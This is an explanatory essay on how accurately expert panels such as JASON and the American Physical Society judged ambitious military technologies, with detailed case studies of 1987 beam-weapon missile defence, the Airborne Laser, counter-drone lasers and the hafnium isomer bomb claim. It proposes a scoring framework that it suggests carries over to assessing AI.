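# How well expert technical reviews have judged ambitious military technologies, and what carries over to AI

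## What is an expert technical review, and how can its verdict be scored?

In an expert technical review, a panel of specialists from outside a programme studies whether its technology can do what its promoters claim. Governments have asked for such reviews since at least the 1940s, many of them on military technologies such as jet engines, intercontinental missiles, anti-missile lasers and particle beams, and interceptors in orbit. The officials who read the reviews can seldom check the physics themselves and may be deciding whether to spend billions of dollars, so it matters how often the panels are right. Experts now face similar questions about artificial intelligence, such as whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The military record is much longer, and much of it can now be checked against what happened.

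A panel's verdict is its conclusion about feasibility, performance or timing. It does not include the panel's policy advice, such as whether to build the weapon, cancel it or spend more on research, because even if events show that a laser was too weak, they cannot show that the money should have gone elsewhere.

Hype is a claim that goes beyond the evidence available when it is made. A hyped technology may still turn out to work, so a panel can be right that a promoter has no case but wrong that the technology will fail. Anyone scoring the panel has to score those two judgements separately.

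### Who does the reviewing

About twenty physicists formed JASON, the best known of the American panels, in January 1960. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) described 30 to 40 scientists, most of them academics and all with top-secret clearances, who spent six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, answering narrow technical questions from government agencies. They do not advise on policy. By May 2026 JASON had about 70 members, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a summary of a Pentagon contract notice. The group has always picked its own members, but its sponsors can drop it, and in 2019 Congress had to tell the Pentagon to keep using it (Federation of American Scientists, 2019).

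The Defense Science Board, which dates from 1956, was closer to its customer, the Pentagon, which appointed its members (up to forty) and set its questions. Task forces of members and other experts then wrote reports with findings, recommendations and a suggested plan for carrying them out, according to the board's *History of the DSB*. In January 2026 the Pentagon merged it with a second advisory board (Department of War, *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board*, 2026). Under the new board's *Charter* (2026), the secretary, the deputy secretary or the under secretary for research sets its tasks in writing, and the secretary or deputy secretary approves its members. They come from government, the armed forces, business and universities, according to its *Board-Membership* page. The board may close its meetings to discuss secret material, and it does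 not advise on individual purchases.

The American Physical Society, the professional body of physicists in the United States, assembles a study group when it thinks a subject needs one. For its 1987 study of directed-energy weapons, which damage their targets with lasers, particle beams or microwaves, the society sought grants from two private foundations. The study group saw classified material, so its report had to go through a security review. Physics Today (1987) recounted how the group handed the finished report to Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, the head of the missile defence programme that hoped to use such weapons. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a later report from the society, came from a panel of university physicists, staff from two nuclear weapons laboratories and people from advocacy groups. The society directed that panel to public material such as congressional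 testimony, government audits and the unclassified summaries of earlier reviews.

The National Academies advise the US government and are made up of eminent scientists who elect their own new members. Their committees usually work at the request of Congress or an agency. Finkbeiner called the National Academy of Sciences highly respected but noted that it prefers unclassified studies, does no research of its own and can take years to report.

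### Four verdicts and four outcomes

The strongest negative verdict a review can give is that an idea breaks known physics, because neither more time nor a bigger budget would change that. In 2008 intelligence officials asked JASON about high-frequency gravitational waves, ripples in space-time for which some people had proposed military uses. The group found the proposed applications "fundamentally wrong" and saw no possible security threat, according to the summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*.

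Often the physics behind a technology is sound, but the technology cannot do the job proposed for it. When the US Army wanted a rail gun, which uses an electric current to drive a projectile along a pair of metal rails, JASON agreed that such a gun could outrange conventional artillery. But making it small enough for a tank would need "too many miracles", in Finkbeiner's account. The gun fell short of its mission requirement, the performance a technology must reach to do the specific job claimed for it. When the required performance and the best performance shown so far can both be expressed as numbers, the ratio between them is the performance gap. A verdict of this type is most useful when it says that the technology cannot meet the requirement by a given year.

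A panel may also decide that a technology could work but is not worth the cost. JASON came close to this in 2003, when it considered biological detectors that were available then or likely within five years and called blanket nationwide deployment unrealistic. Verdicts about cost are hard to score because they are part forecast and part preference. If somebody builds the system anyway, its performance and cost can be checked against the forecast, but whether it was worth the price remains a policy question.

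Expert reviews sometimes conclude that a technology will work. In 1995 JASON concluded that the United States could judge its nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions. According to Finkbeiner, this finding allowed the Clinton administration to sign the treaty banning such tests. Endorsements get less attention than dismissals, perhaps because people find correct endorsements less interesting to retell.

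For scoring, "it breaks known physics" and "it cannot meet the requirement in time" both count as dismissals, and "it will work" counts as an endorsement. "It could work but is not worth the cost" counts as an endorsement of feasibility only, with a cost estimate to check separately. Dismissals and endorsements can each prove right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The technology then did the job | The technology then did not do the job |
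|---|---|---|
| **The panel said it would not** | Wrong dismissal | Correct dismissal |
| **The panel said it would** | Correct endorsement | Wrong endorsement |

To score a panel's verdict, we judge whether the technology "did the job" against the mission and the date that the panel named.

In an invented example, a company promises the army in 2000 that by 2010 it will have a truck-mounted laser that can shoot down artillery shells five kilometres away. Its best beam so far puts 1 kilowatt on a target. A review panel calculates that destroying a shell in the few seconds available takes about 100 kilowatts, a performance gap of 100 times, or two powers of ten. It concludes that the company will not get there by 2010. In 2010 the best beam delivers 20 kilowatts, and the company sells the laser for bringing down small drones, but shells still get through. The panel's verdict is scored as a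 correct dismissal. The laser's success against drones does not count against the panel, because the question was about shells, and neither does a 100-kilowatt model that stops shells in 2018, because that is after the deadline.

Small changes to the story would change the score. If the panel had written that lasers would *never* stop shells, the 2018 success would have made its dismissal wrong. The dismissal would also have been wrong if 20 kilowatts had proved enough to destroy shells in 2010, because the panel would have set the mission requirement at least five times too high. If the company had met its deadline only on a test range, against single shells on a known path, and the mission was to protect a base in wartime, the dismissal would still be correct, because a real opponent would fire salvos or give the shells a reflective coating. Steps an opponent takes to defeat a weapon or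 defence are called countermeasures, and they are part of any mission that involves an opponent.

Under this rule, a panel can score well on a narrow question while its readers miss something valuable. An army might read "no use against shells", for example, and never buy the drone weapon. But it would be worse to judge by whether a technology ever proved useful for anything, because nearly every large programme yields something and almost no promoter could be judged wrong. It is better to keep the score strict and record the missed drone weapon beside it.

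### What makes scoring hard

A negative verdict can end the programme that would have tested it. The Pentagon's research office killed the army's rail gun on JASON's advice, so the army never found out whether the breakthroughs it needed would have come. JASON was quite possibly right, but the cancellation is not evidence that it was. This skews the record towards wrong endorsements, because a wrongly endorsed programme usually continues and fails visibly, while a wrong dismissal may never be discovered once the project is cancelled. Finkbeiner reported that JASON's members guess they have saved the government billions of dollars on technologies that do not work, but that guess rests largely on projects that nobody finished.

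Sometimes another service or country tries the same thing, which provides the missing test if the mission matches. A ship has room and electrical power that a tank lacks, so a rail gun that worked at sea would not refute a verdict about tanks. If nobody tries, the verdict should be recorded as "unscored", and the panel should get no credit for it.

Time estimates raise a different scoring problem. The 1987 physicists estimated that even in the best circumstances, it would take "a decade or more" of intensive research to learn enough for an informed decision on directed-energy weapons, as the summary in the same 1987 issue of Physics Today put it. This estimate sets a minimum but no maximum. It would have been wrong if researchers had settled the question by 1992, but no delay could count against it. It also covers the time needed to reach a decision, which is easy to mistake for the time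 needed to build a weapon. And because it assumes intensive research, a budget cut could be used to excuse almost any result.

JASON's 2012 verdict on superconducting computer logic was easier to score. It judged the technology unlikely to beat CMOS, the ordinary chip technology, on speed or energy use "in the next decade", which gives a named rival, two measures and a deadline. It is sensible to score "unlikely" as a "no", though a panel that says "unlikely" ten times should expect to be wrong once or twice.

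A verdict can give a precise date that is still too far off to help in scoring it. In 2006 JASON studied plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, and concluded that most types had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) noted that the plant that made pits in quantity closed in 1989, so the conclusion can't be fully tested until well into the second half of this century. The best check available now is a progress report such as JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), which found that the material seems to be ageing slowly and that the changes so far cast no doubt on how the weapons would perform today.

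Secrecy also limits what outsiders can check in that report. Congress ordered the study, and JASON finished it in March 2026. *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports that when the group requested the unclassified summary, the agency that runs the weapons laboratories blacked out every word. The agency released the summary on 7 August but withheld the full report, according to Liang. Outsiders can therefore read the verdict but not the measurements behind it, which came from the agency's own laboratories.

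Many reports are classified. Finkbeiner put the share of JASON's studies at half to three-quarters, and the Federation of American Scientists puts it at about half. The federation's list includes a 2018 study of satellite performance that the government classified only after someone asked to see it. Secrecy can also narrow the question before a panel starts work. The physicists' 1987 study covered the characteristics and effects of X-ray lasers but left out how small nuclear explosions might power them, a subject its planners called "inherently classified".

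That leaves the cases people remember, which are an unrepresentative sample. People remember a committee that scoffed at a weapon that later won battles, or a fraud that fooled a ministry for years, but they tend to forget a sound report that quietly stopped a bad idea. Finkbeiner found that even JASON does not formally track what becomes of its studies. Reviewers are also asked a skewed selection of questions. According to one of her sources, a question typically reaches JASON when an agency director suspects that a technology does not work, but the agency's own advisory board is too polite to say so and recommends more research. The director then turns to JASON for a straight answer. A panel that was asked only about such technologies could build up an excellent record by saying "no" every time, so wrong dismissals need as careful a search as exposed hype.

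A success rate should come from a large set of forecasts gathered without regard to how they turned out, not from famous cases. Individual cases can show how a panel reached its verdict and which step of its reasoning held or failed. For this, a case needs a written verdict that predates the outcome, a stated mission, a public text and later events that bear on the answer. The American Physical Society's study of beam weapons meets these requirements well, apart from the flexible deadline in its verdict. The report is public, and nearly forty years of laser development have followed it.

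## Were physicists right about laser and particle-beam weapons against missiles?

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to develop a system that could destroy ballistic missiles before they reached American soil. Planners of the resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, expected lasers and particle beams to play a crucial part, but physicists disagreed about whether they could. Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis wrote in *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* that the American Physical Society set up its study group because of this disagreement. The group released its 424-page report in April 1987.

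Two laser physicists led the study. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard University had shared a Nobel Prize for work on laser spectroscopy, and Kumar Patel of AT&T Bell Laboratories had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Many of the other members came from universities, but some worked for the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories or the US Military Academy. Six senior physicists reviewed the draft, including the laser pioneers Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow.

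The group concentrated on the boost phase, the first minutes of a missile's flight, when its engines are burning. During this phase the missile is a single bright target, but afterwards it can release several warheads and many decoys. Bloembergen and colleagues estimated that the Soviet Union could put half a million or more objects into space this way, and that 100,000 or more would remain even if a boost-phase defence stopped 80% of the missiles. The group also considered using beams to tell warheads from decoys. It did not assess costs, arms control, most of the software problem, or interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it.

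### How the group measured the gap

The group estimated how much energy would destroy a missile, and then how powerful a beam would have to be to deliver that energy over the necessary distance in the time available, allowing for losses on the way. It compared this requirement with the best performance anyone had demonstrated, and usually gave the gap in powers of ten.

A simplified example shows how the calculation runs. A laser beam spreads as it travels, however good the optics, and the narrowest spot it can make is roughly

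spot width = wavelength × distance ÷ mirror width

A hydrogen fluoride laser, which gets its energy from a chemical reaction, emits infrared light with a wavelength of about 2.8 micrometres. A 10 m mirror can focus this light on a missile 1,000 km away to a spot about 0.28 m across, which covers about 780 square centimetres if treated as a square. If the missile fails once each square centimetre has received 10 kilojoules, the beam must deliver about 7.8 megajoules in total. That takes a 20-megawatt laser about 0.4 seconds and a 200-kilowatt laser about 40 seconds.

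A typical intercontinental missile of the 1980s burned its engines for up to five minutes. If the lasers could switch targets instantly, the 20-megawatt laser could destroy about 750 missiles in that time and the 200-kilowatt laser only seven. These numbers are very sensitive to the assumptions. At twice the distance, the laser's spot is twice as wide and has four times the area, so destroying each missile takes four times as long. Much of the later argument was about assumptions of this kind.

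The group examined several types of weapon besides chemical lasers. An excimer laser fires pulses of ultraviolet light from an electrically excited gas. A free-electron laser sends fast electrons through an undulating magnetic field, which makes them give off light. A neutral particle beam is a stream of fast hydrogen atoms that can penetrate a missile and wreck its electronics. The table gives the figures that Bloembergen and colleagues first published. The power needed for the iodine laser and the gap for the free-electron laser were calculated from those figures.

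| Weapon | Best shown | Needed | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride chemical laser | just over 200 kilowatts | about 20 megawatts | at least 100 times |
| Iodine chemical laser | 5 kilowatts | about 500 megawatts | at least 100,000 times |
| Excimer laser | 10 kilojoules a pulse | 100 megajoules a pulse | at least 10,000 times |
| Free-electron laser, 1-micrometre light | 1 megawatt at peak | 100,000 to 1,000,000 megawatts at peak | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |
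| Neutral particle beam, at the required current | accelerators with too low a voltage, on for too little of the time | higher voltage and longer operation | 100 times on each |

A laser weapon needed more than a powerful beam. A laser on the ground would need a flexible mirror to correct for turbulence in the air. Experimenters had managed this at low power with fewer than 100 moving elements, but a weapon would need more than 10,000. Clouds would also block the beam. The group calculated that five sites in separate weather zones would give a 99.7% chance of a clear sky over at least one, which implies that each site would be clouded over about 30% of the time. Lasers in orbit would avoid the clouds but would be exposed to attack, and the group called their survival "highly questionable". All these parts had to improve together, while the Soviet Union would have years to prepare shielding,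 decoys or weapons against the satellites.

Bloembergen and colleagues found too little information to decide whether beam weapons could stop missiles, and estimated that getting it would take a decade or more of intensive research. They also said they could not foresee beam weapons being a substantial part of a missile defence before 2000. That forecast is the easiest part of their verdict to check, because it has a specific mission and date.

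### What the critics disputed

Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, published a 70-page critique within weeks. *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987), published later that year, covers ten disputed points, each with an objection from Canavan and a reply from the two chairmen.

Canavan was right about the first point. The group's summary put the best chemical laser at just over 200 kilowatts, but a chapter of the same report gave more than 1 megawatt. The chairmen blamed a clerical error, which they said arose because the Pentagon changed its secrecy requirements during the seven-month security review. They cut their estimate of the performance gap from a factor of 100 to a factor of 20. In the worked example, a 1-megawatt laser would need about eight seconds for each missile instead of 40. The chairmen added that nobody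 could scale that laser to much higher power, so a weapon would need a different design, which nobody had yet demonstrated.

Canavan thought even 20 was too high and that existing lasers were within a factor of three of a useful weapon. He and Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, said a 5-megawatt laser with a 4 m mirror would be very effective against the Soviet missiles of the day. By the formula above, that laser would make a spot 0.7 m across at 1,000 km and take about ten seconds to deliver 10 kilojoules per square centimetre. One second would be enough against a missile that could withstand only a tenth as much. The two sides could both be right, because they were considering different missiles. The chairmen said they had set their requirement for the shielded missiles a defence would probably face by the time it was ready. Theirs was the better test,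 because a defence has to work against countermeasures.

They also disagreed about distance. Canavan assumed satellites 500 km up, firing over an average of 720 km. The chairmen replied that most designs presented to them had satellites at about 1,000 km and ranges of about 2,000 km, which would require nearly eight times as much power for the same effect. Canavan's lower orbits would reduce the power needed, but the chairmen thought satellites there would be less likely to survive.

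The largest apparent discrepancy was over the average power that a free-electron laser on the ground would need. The group had said 1,000 megawatts, and Canavan answered that 4 megawatts would be enough. However, his figure was for each of many lasers in orbit, while the group had assumed a single laser on the ground that would reach every missile by bouncing its beam off mirrors in space. The chairmen argued that fifty of Canavan's lasers would need 200 megawatts in total, and that the longer path from the ground would spread the beam and raise the requirement at least fivefold, back to 1,000 megawatts. The Pentagon's missile defence office agreed with Canavan that one laser did not have to do everything. But according to the chairmen, the office's own designers had already rejected using many small lasers on the ground.

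The dispute over excimer lasers had a similar cause. Canavan used the group's own equations to calculate that a 6-megajoule pulse would destroy a missile, while the group had said 100 megajoules. He had assumed a spot with a radius of 10 cm, which the chairmen called the minimum for a valid laboratory test. They expected a spot of 30 cm to 1 m on a real missile, after the beam had passed through the air and bounced off several mirrors.

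The group conceded more on electrical power. It had estimated that particle-beam satellites would need 1,000 megawatts while firing, and Canavan put the figure at about 80. The chairmen settled on 200, with a range of 100 to 1,000, and reworded the conclusion. They had also said that each satellite would need 100 to 700 kilowatts just to keep running, and therefore a nuclear reactor. They lowered this to about 100 kilowatts but insisted that even a few tens of kilowatts would require a reactor, partly because radiation would damage solar panels over ten years. The International Space Station has since run for more than two decades on solar panels that supply roughly 100 kilowatts, so the radiation argument was weak. Their other reason, that an enemy could easily damage large panels, is still valid.

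Wood and Canavan told a group of Republican members of Congress that the review's errors all made missile defence look harder than it was. This is a serious objection, because honest mistakes should go in both directions. But most of the supposed errors were differences in assumptions, and the critics were hardly looking for places where the reviewers had been too optimistic. The chairmen said other physicists thought the review was too optimistic.

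### The argument about timing

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon office that ran the programme, collected the criticism in *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987). It praised the technical chapters of the physicists' report but called the conclusions "unduly pessimistic" about the technologies needed for a full-scale development decision in the 1990s. It also said the report was out of date because researchers had made rapid progress while the group was writing. For example, they had operated a free-electron laser in visible light and built a source of ions, the charged atoms that feed a particle beam, that ran continuously with 50% more current than required.

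These were real advances in components, but the office treated the remaining work as easy. It had accelerated the full particle current to 5 million electronvolts and described higher energies as "a modest extrapolation", although the study group wanted a few hundred million electronvolts.

The office's better objection was that nothing in the technical chapters supported the "decade or more" estimate. Petras Avizonis, a member of the group and the technical director for lasers and optics at the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, agreed. He told a newspaper that a ten-year figure was a huge overgeneralisation, that some components might take longer and others much less, and that the group had not examined the question in any great detail. He also read the report as good news for the programme because it identified no law of physics standing in the way.

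The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, criticised the report on other grounds. In *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, Holmes (1987) objected that the group had ignored interceptors that destroy missiles by collision, which he expected to be ready first. That omission limits what anyone can conclude from the report, but it is no reason to doubt the findings on beams. Holmes also claimed that the group had made no serious analysis of the Soviet threat or Soviet countermeasures, although the report has a chapter on the Soviet missile threat and possible countermeasures, and another on the survival of the defence. He was also inconsistent about timing, saying that scientists in the programme had long expected some beam weapons to take at least ten years, and then that research might reach its goals sooner.

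The critics' own forecast can be checked too. Wood and Canavan testified that the chances of an effective defence against nuclear missiles were "quite reasonable" within the next decade and at moderate cost. By 1997 the United States had no such defence of any kind, and it did not decide to build beam weapons in orbit at any point in the 1990s. The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 had removed the main threat and much of the urgency, so the critics could say their schedule never got a fair trial. The study group could say the same about its own estimate, which assumed intensive research.

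The American Physical Society's governing council issued its own statement the day after the study group presented its report to the press. The council opposed any early commitment to deploy the defence and thought an effective one was "likely to be decades" away, if it ever came. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization complained that the council had not consulted several members of the study group and had gone well beyond the group's subject. The council's forecast has held up so far, but its advice on deployment was a matter of policy, and the critics had some reason to say that this advice made a technical report look political.

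### The Airborne Laser

The closest thing to a full test was the Airborne Laser, a megawatt-class chemical laser in a modified Boeing 747 that was meant to circle near an enemy's launch sites and burn through missiles as they rose. Lin's *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) quotes the former air force secretary Sheila Widnall, who thought the Airborne Laser might belong "in this league" with the atomic bomb, the satellite, the jet engine, stealth and the microchip. Such language was common. In 2007, for example, the Defense Science Board wrote that laser weapons would transform warfare.

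The aircraft carried an iodine laser. The best result the 1987 group had found for that type was 5 kilowatts, so engineers had increased its power about 200-fold in two decades. This was a remarkable improvement, but only a little over two of the five powers of ten in the group's estimate.

In 2003 another American Physical Society panel estimated that the aircraft's laser could destroy a liquid-fuelled intercontinental missile from about 600 km away, but a solid-fuelled one, which withstands more heat, from only about 300 km. The aircraft would have to stay within range of the launch site for as long as an attack was possible. At 300 km, it would often have to fly over enemy territory, where fighters and anti-aircraft missiles could reach it.

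On 11 February 2010 the aircraft destroyed a short-range, liquid-fuelled missile off the coast of California while its engines were still burning. Two further attempts that year failed. The February test showed that an airborne laser could destroy a missile in its boost phase, which neither panel had ruled out, but not that it could do so from a safe distance.

Robert Gates, the defence secretary, had already told Congress in 2009 that the laser would have to be 20 to 30 times more powerful to fire from a useful distance. Lin recounted that Gates later ridiculed the idea of "a fleet of laser-bearing 747s circling slowly inside enemy air space". The Pentagon mothballed the aircraft in December 2011. Seven years before the successful test, the 2003 estimate had identified the problem that made the laser unworkable for the mission its promoters described.

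### Lasers against drones in late 2026

Lasers have since been used in combat against drones, which are much easier targets. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system*, Israel's defence ministry disclosed in June 2025 that its lasers had shot down around 40 drones launched by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, in October 2024. *Ukrainian laser weapon achieves first confirmed kill against Russian jet-powered Geran* (Cazalet, 2026) notes that the manufacturer, Rafael, had released footage of an interception in May 2025. The figure of 40 depends on the ministry's word, and the footage came from a company with a product to sell. Lin wrote in spring 2026 that no country had yet documented a battlefield kill with a laser, but if such footage counts as documentation, that statement was about a year out of date.

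Better-documented evidence came in November 2026, when an adviser to Ukraine's president announced that a Ukrainian laser called Blysk had brought down a Russian attack drone and published video of the drone losing height and crashing. He called it a world first, which can be true only in the narrower sense used in CBS News' *Ukraine says it has intercepted a Russian jet-powered drone with a laser* (2026), as the first time a laser had shot down a jet-powered drone. Cazalet now counts at least two countries, Israel and Ukraine, as confirmed users of lasers in combat. He treats similar claims from Türkiye, Russia and the United States as unverified because no footage accompanied them.

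The American record is mixed. *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine* (Cook, 2026) reports that the US military has acknowledged using lasers against drones in the Middle East. In August 2026 the military used a laser to bring down three drones that it attributed to Mexican drug cartels, according to *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border* (Stone, 2026). Earlier that year, American forces used a laser to shoot down one of their own government's drones. Bringing down a drone over the Texas border is also an easier test than doing so in a war, when an opponent may send dozens at once.

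Armies are now buying laser weapons in quantity. In September 2026 the US Army awarded a $464.8 million contract for lasers called LOCUST, which the manufacturer described as the first American production contract for a directed-energy weapon (Lawrence 2026, *Army awards AeroVironment nearly $500M contract for laser weapons*). The company says LOCUST's 30-kilowatt beam can destroy drones several kilometres away for less than $5 a shot. The weapon could be ready for use by early 2028 (Bernstein 2026, *US Army targets 2028 for first high-energy laser counter-drone weapons*). Lin's statement that the United States had not yet fully deployed such a weapon was therefore better supported.

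These lasers still only supplement other defences. Blysk's manufacturer put its range at up to 1 km, and Cook said that lasers work far less well in bad weather and are expensive to set up. Israel received its first operational Iron Beam, a more powerful system, in December 2025 but used it little in the war with Iran early the next year. The air force explained that it would need 14 batteries to make a significant difference.

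The formula from the missile example shows why drones are much easier targets than missiles. A laser that needs a 10 m mirror to make a 0.28 m spot at 1,000 km needs only a 3 cm mirror to make the same spot at 3 km. With a mirror of ordinary size, it can concentrate its beam on a much smaller area. A drone's light body also needs less heat to fail than a shielded missile. LOCUST can therefore use far less power against drones than the 20 megawatts in the 1987 estimate, which is more than 600 times its power.

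### Scoring the 1987 verdict

The study group said that beam weapons would not form a substantial part of a missile defence before 2000, and they did not, so this counts as a correct dismissal. Beam weapons still do not fill that role nearly four decades after the report. The Jerusalem Post cited projections that lasers will need another five to ten years, or longer, before they can defend against long-range ballistic missiles. The later delay does not add to the group's score, because the group never said that beam weapons would always fail.

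The open-ended estimate of a "decade or more" deserves less credit, and Avizonis was probably right that the group had done too little work to support any figure.

The group was right about the year 2000, even though it overstated the gap for chemical lasers fivefold. That error didn't change the conclusion, which rested on gaps of a hundred times or more in several components at once and on an opponent who could respond, rather than on one close comparison. Even if Canavan had been right about every laser, someone would still have had to build the mirrors, aim the beams and keep the satellites intact. The Airborne Laser later reached high power and hit a real missile, but still failed because its range was too short.

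The group did not foresee that lasers would be useful against cheap drones a few kilometres away. Iron Beam and LOCUST use solid-state lasers, which run on electricity and were not among the candidates it assessed. It looked beyond missiles only once, to warn that beams too weak to stop them could still damage satellites. Its question was about targets thousands of kilometres away, so missing the use against drones does not change its score. But a reader in 1987 who took "not ready for missile defence" to mean "not worth developing" would have missed the laser weapons that armies are now buying.

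## How did reviewers judge the hafnium bomb, and why did funding continue?

Reviewers of the hafnium bomb first had to ask whether the effect behind the weapon existed at all, whereas the physicists who judged beam weapons in 1987 knew that lasers worked and had to measure how far they fell short. JASON concluded that nobody had shown that the hafnium effect existed. The Pentagon then funded a programme to develop the idea and a panel to work out how to mass-produce the material.

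### A claim made with a dental X-ray machine

A nuclear isomer is an atomic nucleus stuck in a high-energy state. Most nuclei in such states release the extra energy as gamma rays almost at once, but some isomers keep it for years. Hafnium-178m2 has a large spin about its axis of symmetry, and the lower-energy states it could drop into have much less. This makes the drop so unlikely that half the nuclei in a sample are still in the high-energy state after 31 years. Each nucleus eventually releases about 2.45 million electronvolts (MeV), passing through a second isomeric state with a half-life of 4 seconds.

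In *Accelerated Emission of Gamma Rays from the 31-yr Isomer of 178Hf* (1999), Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, and his colleagues reported that X-rays could speed up the isomer's release of energy. They put about 0.2 micrograms of it in front of a dental X-ray machine, and some of its gamma rays became about 4% more intense. They proposed that an X-ray photon lifted a nucleus into a slightly higher energy state, from which it could fall quickly to its lowest. Laser Focus World's *X-rays trigger gamma rays from hafnium isomer* (1999) described a 60-fold gain, because one photon of 40,000 electronvolts released 2.5 million electronvolts, but this figure left out all the photons that triggered nothing.

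Other physicists objected within weeks. According to Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004), they sent the journal three comments pointing out that the nuclei would have to absorb X-rays about a million times more readily than theory predicted. The critics left open a slim possibility that the atom's electrons were somehow helping. The measured increase was also less than three standard deviations above the background, which is weak evidence when experimenters look at many gamma-ray energies. Among 50 energies, chance alone will push about one up by two standard deviations.

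### What JASON was asked

Much of the story from inside the government comes from one participant, Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who became chief scientist of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1999. In *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, he recalled a briefing by a defence intelligence official shortly before he started the job. The Pentagon had apparently estimated that a five-pound hafnium hand grenade could explode with the force of two kilotons of TNT. The official also said that Russia was interested in isomers and had a large, expensive site of unknown purpose, probably its isomer laboratory.

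Zimmerman thought the weapon was impossible but did not want to rely on instinct. He had in mind Stanford Hooper, the admiral remembered for dismissing Enrico Fermi when Fermi asked the US Navy to fund work on uranium explosives in 1939. So he hired JASON, for $20,000 according to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article by a watchdog group. He asked what mechanism Collins was proposing, and then put four questions that JASON could answer with a yes or a no:

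- Does the mechanism agree with known physics?
- Has Collins's group actually demonstrated faster decay?
- Is anyone likely to produce useful quantities of the isomer within 20 years?
- Is a practical way to release the energy of many nuclei almost at once likely within 20 years?

According to Zimmerman, every answer was no, and JASON "unequivocally dismissed" the experiment. The panel, led by the nuclear theorist Steven Koonin, read the paper and questioned two of its authors. Physics Today quoted more careful wording from the panel, which called the result "a priori implausible" and the experiment "inconclusive, at best". The panel also suggested a definitive test at a synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. The more careful verdict is better, because a poor experiment cannot show that an effect is absent.

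### Checking the energy

The hafnium isomer did store a lot of energy. A gram of hafnium-178 contains about 3.4 × 10²¹ nuclei, so at 2.45 MeV each, a gram of pure isomer holds about 1.3 gigajoules, as much as 300 kg of TNT. Five pounds would hold about 3,000 gigajoules, or 0.7 kilotons. The grenade in Zimmerman's briefing would therefore have had to release nearly three times as much energy as it contained. It would also have given off about 2 kilowatts of gamma radiation while the soldier held it.

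At least one promotional figure was too low. Collins told a Pentagon panel that a golf ball filled with the isomer would match 10 tons of explosive, but a golf ball of pure isomer would hold the energy of about 170 tons. However, nobody had anything close to pure isomer. *Testing the Physics of Nuclear Isomers* (Hazi, 2005) reports that the samples national laboratories later made for their own tests contained about 4 parts isomer to 10,000 parts ordinary hafnium-178.

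The harder problem was getting the energy out. By 2007, Zimmerman wrote, even Collins conceded that triggering took photons of 11 keV and that only one in 600 would work. This gives a simple energy budget for each decay:

energy in = 600 × 11 keV = 6.6 MeV

energy out = 2.45 MeV

William Herrmannsfeldt, a Stanford physicist, made a more detailed estimate from Collins's data. He assumed that half the hafnium was isomer and allowed for X-rays absorbed in the wrong place, which raised the energy required to 16 MeV. Neither figure includes the energy wasted in making X-rays. In *An Assessment of Nuclear Isomers as an Energy Storage Medium*, Hartouni (2008) calculated that even the strong effect Collins first reported would return at most about a tenth of the energy in the X-rays, and about a hundred-thousandth of the energy needed to produce them.

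On Collins's figures, an engine or a battery could not work, and a bomb could not sustain a chain reaction. In a chain reaction, the first decays would trigger the next ones without more X-rays from outside, so each decay would have to trigger at least one more on average. Even if all 2.45 MeV from one decay turned into 11 keV photons, with no losses, that would make about 220 photons, enough to trigger about 0.37 further decays. Each round would be about a third as large as the one before, and the reaction would die out.

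JASON had found another obstacle to a bomb. The isomer constantly emits photons as it decays, so if a chain reaction were possible, these photons would start it too early. The material would blow itself apart before much of it had reacted, so the weapon was "guaranteed to fizzle".

### Repeating the experiment

Physicists from the Livermore, Los Alamos and Argonne national laboratories followed JASON's suggestion. In March 2001 they used a synchrotron at Argonne whose X-ray beam was more than 100,000 times as intense as the dental machine's, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Physicists Challenge Reports of Accelerated Decay of Nuclear Excited State* (2001). With a beam that intense, they could not have missed the effect if Collins was right.

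In *Search for X-ray-induced Acceleration of the Decay of the 31-year Isomer*, Ahmad, Banar and colleagues turned an X-ray beam on for 11 seconds and off for 22, repeating the cycle for about eight hours with each of three samples. Triggered nuclei would collect in the 4-second state, so extra gamma rays should appear as soon as the beam went off and then fade, with about 85% of them arriving in the first 11 seconds. The team therefore compared gamma-ray counts from the first and second 11 seconds of each beam-off interval, which also avoided interference from scattered X-rays. The two counts agreed to within 2%.

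A null result is most useful when it includes an upper limit, the largest effect the experiment could have missed. Physicists measure this kind of triggering by its integrated cross section, which describes how readily nuclei absorb X-rays across a range of energies. Collins had reported 10⁻²¹ cm² keV. The Argonne limit was 2 × 10⁻²⁷ cm² keV for X-rays of 20 to 60 keV, 500,000 times smaller. If triggered nuclei somehow skipped the 4-second state, the limit was about ten times higher, but still far below the claim.

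Collins replied that newer experiments put the triggering energy below 20 keV, and that aluminium in the Argonne samples had blocked X-rays that weak. The objection was reasonable, and the team answered it by plating thin layers of hafnium onto beryllium, which lets these X-rays through. *Search for X-ray-induced Decay of the 31-year Isomer of 178Hf* (Ahmad, Banar and colleagues) again found no effect at any energy where one had been claimed. Collins then objected that the new samples contained too little isomer.

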